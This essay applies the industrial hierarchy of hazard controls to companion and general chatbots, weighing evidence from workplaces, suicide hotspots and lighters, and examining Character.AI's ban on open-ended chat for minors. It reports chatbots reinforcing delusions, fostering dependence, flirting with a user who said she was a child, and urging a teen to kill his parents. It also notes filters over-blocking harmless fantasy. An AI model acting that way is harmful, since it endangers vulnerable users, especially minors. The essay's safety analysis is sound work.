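# Applying the industrial hierarchy of hazard controls to harmful chatbot conversations

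## The hierarchy of controls and what counts as a hazard in a conversation

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking of protective measures that safety professionals use to decide how to deal with a danger at work. It puts measures that remove the danger at the top and measures that rely on people to be careful around it at the bottom. The ranking grew out of twentieth-century industrial practice, and many employers, regulators and standards bodies now teach some version of it.

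Chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, pose a similar problem. Companies design and market companion chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play. General chatbots such as ChatGPT serve many tasks, and some people also turn to them for emotional support. Most users of either kind come to no evident harm, but journalists, clinicians and litigants have described suicides, delusions and dependence among vulnerable users, people whose age, isolation, mental illness or current crisis makes a conversation more likely to hurt them. Some of the measures that companies and legislatures have adopted in response keep teenagers out of certain conversations, while others only put a line of text on the screen. We can use the hierarchy to predict which of these will protect more people, but it comes from industry, and the prediction needs evidence from conversations before anyone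 relies on it.

### The five levels

The best-known version of the hierarchy comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body. Its *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, which employers should work through from the top.

Elimination removes the hazard at its source, as when a plant changes its process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer. For example, a printer might switch from solvent-based inks to plant-based ones. Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but keep it away from the worker. Ventilation does this for fumes, and OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a worksheet from the US workplace regulator, adds machine guards and interlocks (devices that stop a machine when someone opens its guard). Administrative controls change how people work, through training,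 job rotation, rest breaks or a slower production line, so that they are exposed to the hazard less often or for less time. Personal protective equipment (PPE), such as respirators, gloves and hard hats, comes last.

The order follows from how much each level depends on what people do. The top three, in NIOSH's words, control exposures "without significant human interaction". A machine guard protects tired workers and new ones equally well, even on a night shift with no supervisor around. The bottom two need continuous effort from workers and their supervisors. A respirator, for example, protects a worker only if it fits and the worker wears it properly every time.

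The hierarchy ranks controls by their general effectiveness, so a badly built guard can still protect less than a well-run training programme. NIOSH tells employers to provide PPE while they are developing better controls, or when other controls don't reduce exposure enough. It also tells them to compare a substitute's risks with the original's, because a replacement can bring a new hazard as bad as the old one. Safety practitioners call that a regrettable substitution, and the usual example is the plastics industry's move from bisphenol A to bisphenol S. Elimination and substitution can be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed, but the hardest to adopt once it is running. A review of workplace interventions has tried to measure how well the order holds up in practice.

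### Where warnings belong

For chatbot users, the nearest equivalent to personal protective equipment (PPE) is information that the company displays in the hope that users will protect themselves, such as a notice that the companion is not a person, a helpline number, or a suggestion to take a break. Warnings therefore take fifth place here, where NIOSH puts PPE.

Versions of the hierarchy differ on where warnings belong. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, describes NIOSH's pyramid as one version of a flexible idea and groups warnings with procedures and PPE as the lowest-ranked options, which depend on the worker. OSHA classes warnings as administrative controls. ANSI Z10, the American standard for safety management systems, ranks them separately, between engineering and administrative controls (*The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls*, Occupational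 Health & Safety, 2024). WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2026) has six levels and puts "systems that increase awareness" above rules and training. Under ANSI Z10 or the Saskatchewan version, a notice in the chat window might outrank a time limit that a parent sets.

The disagreement is partly about what a warning is. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's physical examples are lights, indicators and the beepers on reversing vehicles. A reversing beeper sounds only while the vehicle is moving backwards, and it alerts workers to a danger they may not have seen, so they can step aside at once. A standing notice that a companion chatbot is software does none of this. NIOSH has a second hierarchy, for general wellbeing at work, that fits such notices better. NIOSH (2016) gives its levels as eliminate, substitute, redesign, educate and encourage personal change. CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, lists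 email and text message prompts as examples of the last level, and an on-screen suggestion to log off and get some sleep is much the same thing. The case for ranking a message last is weaker if it appears only when the software has detected distress, because it then works somewhat like a reversing beeper.

Product designers use a shorter hierarchy, which may suit chatbots better than the workplace one. It starts with inherently safe design, then moves to guards and protective devices, and ends with information for use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes this order from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and uses it to arrange safety measures for the most capable AI models, from the training data outward to the wider ecosystem, again with warnings last.

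### Hazard, exposure and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard, a hazardous situation and harm, which everyday speech runs together. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, describes them as a chain, in that order. A hot surface is a hazard, a person within reach of it is in a hazardous situation because they are exposed to it, and a burn is the harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) sets out the chain in a form that also includes psychological hazards.

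In a conversation, the hazard is something the chatbot does, or a kind of conversation it will hold, that can injure a person. Exposure is how often, for how long, at what hour and in what state of mind the person encounters it. Harm is the injury that results, such as a suicide attempt, a psychotic episode or the loss of friends. A chatbot that plays along with delusions is hazardous even when only untroubled people are using it, just as an unguarded saw is hazardous even when idle.

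Investigators can therefore look for hazards without waiting for victims. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* uses a second AI model to score each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. The analysis concentrates on 13 of these, including failing to challenge suicidal thinking, playing along with delusional beliefs, using manipulative language and promoting dependence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, also distinguishes hazards from losses. It argues that AI research neglects the best option, which is to design "inherently safe" systems where the points of hazard do not exist.

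The fullest discussion from NIOSH's side of whether software can be a hazard in the industrial hygienist's sense is *You vs. the Robot Factory* (Sadowski, 2025), an article that NIOSH funded but that gives the author's own views. Sadowski argues that safety professionals can handle AI as they handled nanomaterials, by extending their existing methods. Algorithms have no physical substance, so they cannot create new chemical or mechanical hazards, but they can change the odds of existing ones, such as a forklift hitting someone. Software can, however, directly create psychosocial hazards by changing how people work and relate to one another. Sadowski counts workers' emotional attachment to robots or chatbots among the sources of hazard, and adds that the designers may have intended it.

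Sadowski proposes a science of "algorithmic hygiene" that would link a system's characteristics to health outcomes and have two families of controls. Employers can carry out work-design controls, such as training staff in how the forklift behaves. Only the developer, often an outside vendor, can carry out software-design controls. Sadowski also says that elimination "should not be neglected". For example, a plain door switch might be safer than a machine-vision camera system that shuts off dangerous machinery when someone walks in. Sadowski and NIOSH director Howard presented this approach on the institute's site in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (2025). These ideas are still proposals. Sadowski noted in 2025 that no official guidance on workplace AI safety existed, and *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle*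 (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) still found little integration of occupational health into AI development. All of this work is about employees, so it doesn't cover a teenager at home.

### Four hazards

The broadest collection of cases involving children comes from Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a minor or credibly might have, most of them from the OECD's incident monitor. They gave every incident one code for the failure most directly behind it and, where the reports allowed, one for the harm to the individual child. The most common harm was to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm, with 409. The main failure lay in how people had designed, deployed or governed the product in 779 incidents, and in the technical behaviour of the model in 196.

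That split supports looking at product design, but the data have limits. The collection includes image generators, recommendation feeds, robotaxis and a school weapons detector, so none of the totals describes chatbots alone. The coders agreed only moderately on failure types (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions). The figures count news reports, lawsuits and regulatory actions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs per user or whether any control would have prevented it.

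The most serious of the four hazards is a mishandled suicidal crisis, in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts and the chatbot carries on as before, agrees, or makes things worse. Jiao and colleagues trace the case of a 14-year-old who spent months in a relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a companion service, and died by suicide. They list the lack of any crisis routing when he showed signs of self-harm as one of the contributing failures. Such cases are stronger evidence of what happened in the conversations than of what caused the death. However, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly to disclosures of distress and share reliable resources. Its panel of experts agreed that chatbots are probably harming people and that nobody can yet measure how much.

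Emotional dependence builds slowly, and it can do so without any single message looking wrong. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums and used language models to sort them by theme. Trouble with self-regulation was the largest of five groups. Its most common theme was addiction, dependency and the displacement of human relationships, with 176 posts, or 14.85%. (That percentage implies a base of about 1,185 posts, roughly half of the collection.) One of the forums is called r/ChatbotAddiction, so the share can't be generalized to all users, but the posts show that people describe the problem in themselves without prompting from a clinician or lawyer. Among children, Jiao and colleagues found 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use, and named overreliance or misleadingly human-like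 design as the main failure in 146. They expect these numbers to be too low, because dependence rarely produces an event that anyone reports.

Chatbots can also reinforce delusions. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* (2025) retells two cases from newspaper reports. After long exchanges with a chatbot, Allan Brooks spent three weeks in 2025 convinced that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Thongbue Wongbandue left home in New Jersey to meet a woman who did not exist. *Technological folie à deux* proposes that chatbots reinforce delusions by creating a "single-person echo chamber", in which users hear their own interpretations come back amplified and apparently confirmed from outside. The paper describes much of this as speculative and its prevalence as unknown.

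OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users that the company's chief executive had recently claimed. It is unknown how many of them would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* warns that early symptoms may drive heavy use, which may then make the symptoms worse.

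The remaining hazard is sexual or manipulative content in conversations with minors. My AI, the chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app in 2023, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and a companion chatbot suggested to a teenager that he kill his parents. Both cases are in the collection by Jiao and colleagues. The collection's 447 incidents of sexualization and sexual exploitation are poor evidence about chat, because the codebook defines those categories by sexual depictions of minors and the trade in them, which is mostly a different problem. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* lists the sexual exploitation of teenagers among the harms of companion chatbots but gives no count.

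It is often hard to tell in advance who is vulnerable to these hazards. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told TIME that a chatbot alone was unlikely to induce psychosis in someone with no other risk factors, but that "people may not know they have this kind of risk." A control that works only for users who recognise their own vulnerability will not protect these people.

### Sorting the controls

Most measures can be placed in the hierarchy by asking only who must notice, decide or act before the control protects anyone. A control ranks higher when fewer people have to do something and when it depends less on the person in danger.

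The table gives one possible control at each level for a hypothetical case in which a lonely 16-year-old has been talking to a companion chatbot after midnight for several weeks, and whose messages have lately turned hopeless. Confiding in a chatbot is not unusual at that age. Brookings cites surveys in which 64% of teenagers use chatbots, 18% use them for advice on personal issues and 15% for companionship.

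| Level | In a factory | For the 16-year-old | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | Stop using the toxic chemical | The service offers minors no open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with no fixed task, script or end point | The company, once |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | The company swaps the model for one that flatters less and does not profess love | The company, once |
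| Engineering guard | Fit a machine guard or interlock | A crisis classifier, software that estimates from the text whether a user is at risk, halts the role-play and brings in human help | The company, which must build and maintain it |
| Administrative control | Rotate jobs, schedule breaks | A parent sets the app to close at 11 p.m. | The parent, who must know of the app, find the setting and keep it on |
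| Warning (in place of PPE) | Wear a respirator | A notice says that the companion is not human and gives a helpline number | The teenager, who must read it, take it seriously and call |

The controls in the bottom row rely most on the user, who is alone late at night and is the person least able to carry them out. This is the only argument for the ranking, and it is plausible but not yet supported by evidence.

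A measure's level depends on how it works, whatever the company calls it, so similar features can belong to different levels. A night-time cut-off that a parent may switch on is an administrative control. If the company builds the same cut-off into every minor's account and nobody can turn it off, it comes close to an engineering guard, because one of NIOSH's marks of a good engineering control is that users cannot modify it or interfere with it. A helpline card triggered by a classifier is a hybrid, because the card appears automatically but the teenager still has to make the call.

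Even elimination depends more on people here than in a factory. The company has to know who is under 18, and a user can defeat the control by entering a false date of birth. Jiao and colleagues describe self-declared age as "trivially bypassed". They would keep intimate role-play and companion-style framing off by default for minors and use age checks stronger than self-declaration.

A control's strength also varies with the hazard. The crisis classifier in the table might work very well on the night a user's messages turn hopeless but do nothing about the weeks of growing attachment before it. Jiao and colleagues argue that in the Character.AI case, checks on one output at a time could not have caught a harm that built up over months. They call for evaluation of whole sessions, a view for guardians and mandatory escalation. Elimination would cover all four hazards for any minor the company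 correctly identifies.

No published work appears to map every level of the hierarchy onto companion chatbots, and neither NIOSH nor anyone else has endorsed the mapping in the table. Parts of it do have precedents. WorkSafe Saskatchewan applies the hierarchy to stress and harassment as well as to machinery. *The Airman's Edge Project* applied it to suicide prevention in the US Air Force, reasoning that removing a hazard can protect many people at once without relying on individuals to change their behaviour. A York proposal ranks controls for AI systems in general. The closest work on companion chatbots is Brookings' *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), which treats them as a public health problem with three layers of harm (missing guardrails, addictive design and disrupted social skills) and finds that most legislation deals only with the first.

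### Two differences from a factory

A worker's employer buys the machines, trains and supervises the staff, and must supply respirators when better controls are not enough. Someone who talks to a chatbot at home has nobody in that position. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* lists a duty of care among the obligations lawmakers might consider imposing on AI developers to protect minors. In Sadowski's terms, nobody is responsible for the work-design half of the controls. A parent may take on some of it, usually without training, and a lonely adult may have no one to do so. Administrative controls are therefore likely to be weaker in the home than on the shop floor, and more of the burden falls on software design. Companies control that design, and Brookings argues that they need to keep users talking for as long as possible.

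The other difference is that a chatbot user may value the conversation that does the harm, whereas workers do not value solvent fumes. In testimony to a US House committee, Wei (2025) listed basic emotional support and help with relationships among the possible benefits of chatbots, and emotional dependence, worsening loneliness and social withdrawal among the risks. Much the same use can lead to either. NIOSH says that the best engineering controls do not interfere with the work, but a safeguard that interrupts an intimate conversation can hardly avoid interfering with it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which abrupt refusals themselves caused distress.

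Some people think the trade is easy for minors. A response in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* holds that certain applications are inherently dangerous and need categorical limits instead of guardrails, which amounts to an argument for elimination. Such limits are hard to draw. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that policy cannot meaningfully separate companion chatbots from general ones that people use for companionship, because the risks come from their shared technology and design. If that is right, a teenager who loses a companion app can have much the same conversation with a homework helper. Safety researchers call it displacement when a risk blocked in one place moves to another, and it could cancel some of the benefit of elimination.

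## What workplaces and bridges show about barriers, signs and training

Researchers have tested the ranking where they can count injuries or deaths before and after a change. Most of these studies concern workplace accidents. A smaller number look at suicide at bridges and cliffs, which is closer to the problem of chatbots because the danger lies partly in the person's own state of mind. In both settings, the evidence favours changing the surroundings over appealing to the individual, though signs worked better at bridges than the workplace studies would suggest.

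### Engineering and training at work

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 measures against workplace accidents. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared the change in one group with that in a comparison group, and 54 tracked injuries over time. They concluded that engineering controls prevent more injuries than other approaches, particularly when they need no "decision-to-use", meaning that they protect people without anyone having to choose to use them. Training was ineffective unless employers combined it with other measures.

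The review reports most of its results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group, and a ratio of 0.28 means the odds of an injury were 72% lower. In non-randomised comparisons with up to a year of follow-up, engineering controls had a pooled ratio of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.10 to 0.75. Teaching and education had a ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.56 to 1.46, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

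That gap is less decisive than it looks because the 0.28 rests on only two measures, a safer knife for opening boxes and a redesigned hospital container for used needles and blades. The container's odds ratio was 0.18 for injuries from containers, but 0.85 for all sharps injuries. The only randomised trial in this group, of needles with a safety device, gave 0.72, with an interval that included no effect and some harm.

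Comparisons within one industry are more informative because the hazard stays roughly the same. The review contains three such pairs. The table gives their odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Setting | Change to the equipment | Measure aimed at the workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young workers opening boxes | Safer case cutter: 0.51 (0.19–1.37) | Short training sessions on cutters: 0.91 (0.39–2.12) |
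| Hospital wards | Needles with a safety device: 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | One-hour group discussion: 0.45 (0.15–1.31) |
| Logging in West Virginia | Tree-cutting machines in place of some chainsaw work: 0.27 (0.14–0.52) | Eight hours of training for company representatives, plus site visits: 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |

Only the logging machines had a clear effect. On the hospital wards, the discussion did better than the needles, the reverse of the hierarchy's order, but the trial was too small to distinguish either from no effect.

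The best evidence on safeguards that people must choose to use also comes from needles. In two of the healthcare studies, managers trained staff on a safer device and then removed the old ones, and needlestick injuries fell to 20% and 49% of their earlier rate. A Texas hospital introduced safer devices but left the older ones within reach, and its rate fell only to 78%. The safer devices differed between studies, so access to the older ones may not explain the whole difference. Similarly, when a medical centre bought mobile equipment for lifting patients, few staff used it and injuries didn't fall.

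Dyreborg and colleagues compared passive controls, which work automatically, with active ones, which a worker has to operate. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, the odds ratio was 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. They read this as a sign that passive controls work better, but the two figures are practically equal. The controlled studies showed a larger effect for passive controls, with an odds ratio of 0.31, but the review reports no comparable figure for active controls. The pooled figures are therefore weaker evidence than the review suggests, and the idea that controls work better when nobody has to decide to use them depends on individual cases such as the needles.

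Some measures low in the hierarchy worked well. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways to make its drivers safer. An information campaign had no measurable effect (1.39, not statistically significant), but a group bonus for avoiding accidents gave 0.72, a day's worth of driver training gave 0.60, and small-group discussions gave 0.53. The discussion groups met three times to talk about road safety, and the company had agreed to follow up their suggestions, so the discussions involved more than persuasion. Protective equipment, the bottom level of the hierarchy, had an even larger effect. An employer of metalworkers in Norway made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored the rule after two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and were still low ten years later.

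Calling safety training "ineffective" is a little too strong, but it improves what people know much more than it improves safety. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, combined 157 studies and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit in which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The effect was 1.18 on what trainees learned, 0.61 on how far they applied it on the job, 0.26 on indicators of safety overall and 0.15 on workers' own health and well-being. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, another meta-analysis, found a similar decline, from 0.87 for safety knowledge to 0.25 for taking part in safety activities.

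Laws show the same difference. Dyreborg and colleagues found that a US rule requiring training in surface mines did not meaningfully reduce injuries, but a law requiring safer needles reduced needlestick injuries (0.68, interval 0.66 to 0.70).

The review can't test the hierarchy level by level. It counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it can't show how those three levels rank, and it found only two studies of administrative controls, too few to draw a conclusion. The searches ended in July 2015. About a third of the studies were high quality, a quarter were moderate and the rest were poor. The review also left out purely mental harm, deliberate self-injury and diseases that develop through long exposure, which together make up most of the harm that people attribute to chatbots.

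### Barriers and signs at bridges

Studies of places where suicides happen repeatedly fill part of that gap. Randomised trials are almost impossible there, so researchers compare the number of deaths per year before and after a change. They report the incidence rate ratio, which is the later rate divided by the earlier one.

*Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Too and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 studies. Where the only measure was restricting access, usually with a barrier or a net, there were about 7 deaths for every 100 expected from the earlier rate (interval 2 to 19). Where the only measure was encouraging people to seek help, for example with signs giving a helpline number, there were about 39 deaths per 100 expected (interval 19 to 80). No study had tested patrols or surveillance alone.

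The 39 is based on very few studies. An earlier review by Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), also called *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, found three evaluations of signs or crisis telephones, and two of those programmes had also introduced police or volunteer patrols. The third programme put up signs with the number of the Samaritans, a British helpline, in 26 car parks in the New Forest in England. Deaths there fell from 10.0 a year over ten years to 3.3 a year over the next three, while comparable forest districts saw no change. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) searched again for studies that also counted deaths elsewhere, and the New Forest study was still the only one to test encouraging people to seek help without other measures.

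The evidence for barriers is stronger, partly because Auckland removed them from a bridge in 1996, to improve its appearance, and installed better ones in 2003. Cox and colleagues report 1.0 death a year with the old barriers, 3.2 without them, and none in the first years after the new ones went up. A general fall in suicide could not easily explain why deaths rose and then fell. The usual explanation is that a barrier gives time to someone who is acting on impulse or is undecided.

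Even so, a sign that prevents about 60 in every 100 deaths would be well worth having, and no one would have predicted that effect from the workplace studies of education. Unlike a safety lecture, a helpline sign stands where the danger is and offers something to do at once, which is to call a trained person. The reader still has to decide to call and may then have to act on the advice. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of crisis services, describes a study of the US national helpline in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care.

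### Whether the deaths move elsewhere

*The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013), an early meta-analysis, pooled nine studies and found 86% fewer jumping suicides at the protected sites but 44% more at sites nearby. Overall, jumping suicides in the cities concerned fell by 28%. The increase at nearby sites partly supports opponents of barriers, who often argue that anyone a barrier stops will go somewhere else.

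A hypothetical city shows how these three figures can fit together. Suppose that 100 people a year die there by jumping, 55 at one bridge and 45 elsewhere. After the city builds a barrier, annual deaths at the bridge decrease by 86% to about 8, while those elsewhere increase by 44% to about 65. The new total is 73, close to the 28% reduction that the meta-analysis found. The barrier has prevented 47 deaths at the bridge, but 20 have shifted to other sites. Displacement would therefore cancel about two-fifths of the benefit, which is a serious loss but not a reason to reject the barrier.

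Later evidence makes even that estimate look too high. According to Too and colleagues, the 44% came largely from one study in Toronto. In that study, published in 2010, Sinyor and Levitt reported that deaths at a viaduct fell to zero while jumping deaths elsewhere in the city rose. In 2017, with more years of data, Sinyor and colleagues found no change at the other sites. Too and colleagues' meta-analysis includes this longer series and separately examines the places to which deaths might have moved. The table gives its results for sites where the authorities restricted access and did nothing else.

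| Deaths counted | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the protected site | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| At more distant sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| At other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| By the same method, anywhere in the area | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| By other methods | 1.04 | 0.90–1.22 |
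| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

Nearby sites of the same type, such as the next bridge along, saw no change on average, though the interval is wide. The 1.19 for sites of other types could reflect chance or a real increase. It is probably somewhat too high, because the analysis couldn't adjust for population growth, which adds deaths everywhere over time. Too and colleagues conclude that the displacement argument is "likely to be false". The 0.77 supports this conclusion for deaths by the same method, since a complete shift to other sites would have left that figure near 1.

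The estimate of 0.97 for all suicides is not precise enough to show either that barriers save nobody or that they cut suicide by 3%. Too and colleagues point out that the method used at a protected site may account for only about 5% of suicides in an area. If deaths by that method fall by 23% and nobody turns to another, the total falls by little more than 1%, for a ratio of about 0.99. If everyone turns to another method, the ratio is 1.00. The interval from 0.83 to 1.14 includes both ratios, so the estimate can't distinguish between these outcomes, but it does make a large rise or fall in the total unlikely.

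Too and colleagues suggest that people choose a particular place for its reputation or its personal meaning, and that another bridge is therefore not an equivalent. An earlier Australian study supports this, finding that more than 70% of those who died at such places lived over 5 km away.

### Warnings and safer design in consumer products

Whether people obey a warning depends heavily on how much effort it takes. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017), a discussion of how companies should word recall notices, describes an experiment that Wogalter and colleagues published in 1989. A sign on a door said that the door was broken and could cause injury. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was only a few feet away. Similarly, signs about eye injuries in racquetball led more players to wear goggles only when the goggles were right beside the court.

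Warnings about distressing material have a different aim, which is to protect people's feelings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* combined the experiments on notices that warn readers or viewers about what is coming, and found that the notices had no overall effect on emotional responses. These warnings are closer to the chatbot case than a broken door is, since the harm is mental. However, a notice before an upsetting text differs from a helpline number for someone in crisis, so its failure is weak evidence about the signs in the New Forest.

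Cigarette lighters show how a design change can protect people who wouldn't understand a warning. In the early 1990s, children under five playing with lighters started more than 5,000 house fires a year in the United States, killing about 150 people, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Most of these children were three or four years old. CPSC's *Child-Resistant Lighters Protect Young Children* explains that children of that age are curious about fire but don't understand the danger. Advice could only work through their parents, who often left lighters within reach. From 1994 the commission required disposable lighters and most novelty ones to pass a test in which at least 85% of a panel of young children failed to operate them.

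Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, compared fires from before and after the standard. Other changes could also have reduced fires over the decade, so they used older children, whom the standard was not meant to stop, as a comparison group. Children under five started 71% of the lighter fires in 1985–87 and 48% in 1997–99. After adjustment for population, the odds ratio was 0.42, a fall of 58% relative to the older children. They estimated that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998. When CPSC adopted the standard, it had forecast that about 100 deaths a year would be prevented. Smith worked for CPSC, so this was not an outside evaluation, and the fires came from departments that had agreed to report them. Even so, the comparison group makes the result fairly convincing.

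The commission considered leaving the matter to industry, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1210.5 Findings* (2012) gives its reasons for not doing so. It expected that most manufacturers would not follow a voluntary standard, while a mandatory one would add about 20 cents to the price of a lighter and bring benefits worth at least twice its cost. It also foresaw that some adults who found the new lighters awkward might go back to matches. Its chairman told parents not to relax, calling the mechanism "a second line of defense" for when a child gets hold of a lighter.

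Some design standards have had less clear results. Several countries have required cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is smoking them. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents* cites several studies that found fewer fires, but also one by Bonander and colleagues that found no significant effect on fire deaths across the 50 US states. Some researchers suspect that the new cigarettes give off more carbon monoxide and tar, which would make them a regrettable substitution, though the evidence is unsettled.

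### What carries over to chatbots

The finding most likely to carry over to chatbots concerns whether people must decide to use a safeguard, and it supports ranking built-in safeguards above optional settings. Based on the needle studies, a company that offers a safer version but keeps the riskier one available will probably lose part of the benefit. The New Forest signs also strengthen the case for expecting a helpline message to help more than its low rank suggests, provided that it appears when someone is in danger and connects them directly to a person.

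The size of these effects does not carry over to chatbots. A bridge barrier blocks access to the means of death, whereas a chatbot guard changes one influence on someone who may have other means within reach. Nobody should expect such a guard to cut every 100 deaths to 7. A barrier also works without anyone having to identify who is at risk, because it blocks everyone, and people who are just crossing the bridge lose only some of the view. A crisis classifier has to identify who is at risk, so it will miss some people in danger and interrupt others who are not.

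Delay makes sense in a suicidal crisis because the crisis may pass. It makes much less sense for emotional dependence or a delusion that has built up over weeks, and neither the workplace review nor the bridge studies looked at harm of that kind. The Norwegian goggles example is not much help here either, because a teenager who ignores a time limit can't be dismissed the way a worker can.

The reassuring results on displacement need the most caution when applied to chatbots, because travelling to another bridge gives people time to change their minds, while a user can install another companion app in a minute. But someone attached to one character may not accept another in its place, just as people seem not to treat one bridge as equivalent to another. That could limit displacement among dependent users, though it would also make losing the character more painful.

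Chatbot safeguards will also be harder to evaluate than bridge barriers. Researchers can count deaths at a bridge, yet they could not detect a barrier's effect in the total number of suicides. A change to a single chatbot is unlikely to show up in national statistics either. Most studies will have to measure something closer to the conversation, such as whether the model stopped encouraging a delusion or whether the user contacted a helpline, and infer the effect on harm from that.

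## Elimination at Character.AI, which ended open-ended chat for minors

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. This is the clearest case so far of a chatbot company removing a hazard instead of guarding against it or warning about it. Character.AI lets people write their own characters and talk to them. At the time of the ban it had about 20 million monthly users and more than 10 million characters, including anime heroes and unlicensed "therapists".

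### From filters to a ban

The ban followed a year of lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose case Jiao and colleagues traced, died by suicide in 2024, and his family sued the company that October. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Two families in Texas also sued, accusing it of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17.

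TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes several other safeguards the company added before the ban. The table shows where each measure falls in the hierarchy.

| When | Measure | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Block on sexual dialogue with minors | Engineering guard |
| Before the ban | Helpline link when a chat touches on self-harm or suicide | Part guard, part warning |
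| Before the ban | Reminder after an hour of chat | Warning |
| Before the ban | Reports to parents on time spent and favourite characters | Administrative control |
| From 29 October 2025 | Two-hour daily cap for minors, falling over the following weeks | Close to an engineering guard, because the company imposed it |
| By 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chat for minors | Elimination |
| November 2025 | Scripted "Stories" for minors | Substitution |

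The earlier safeguards appear to have let some harmful conversations through. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied young people's posts on the company's official Discord server between December 2024 and March 2025. Some complained that adult characters had made sexual advances to the underage characters they were playing. Others also complained that the filters blocked ordinary fantasy violence, such as a dragon attacking a village. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 journalists found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

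The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern is a good reason to move up the hierarchy, since filters do little about dependence. However, Futurism pointed out that the announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence of harm the company had.

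For the next four weeks, minors could chat for up to two hours a day, and the company said it would lower that limit as the deadline approached. Blake and colleagues cite a company figure of 75 minutes a day for the average user and a co-founder's estimate of about two hours. The cap therefore mainly affected heavy users at first. The company began phasing out the chats on 24 November, starting in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

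Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with Stories, in which a teenager picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as a structured plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reported that the company had promised Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats, and that safety advocates were unconvinced. Stories keeps some of the fantasy but gives users much less opportunity to confide in a character, which removes a source of comfort as well as a hazard.

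### Elimination for minors only

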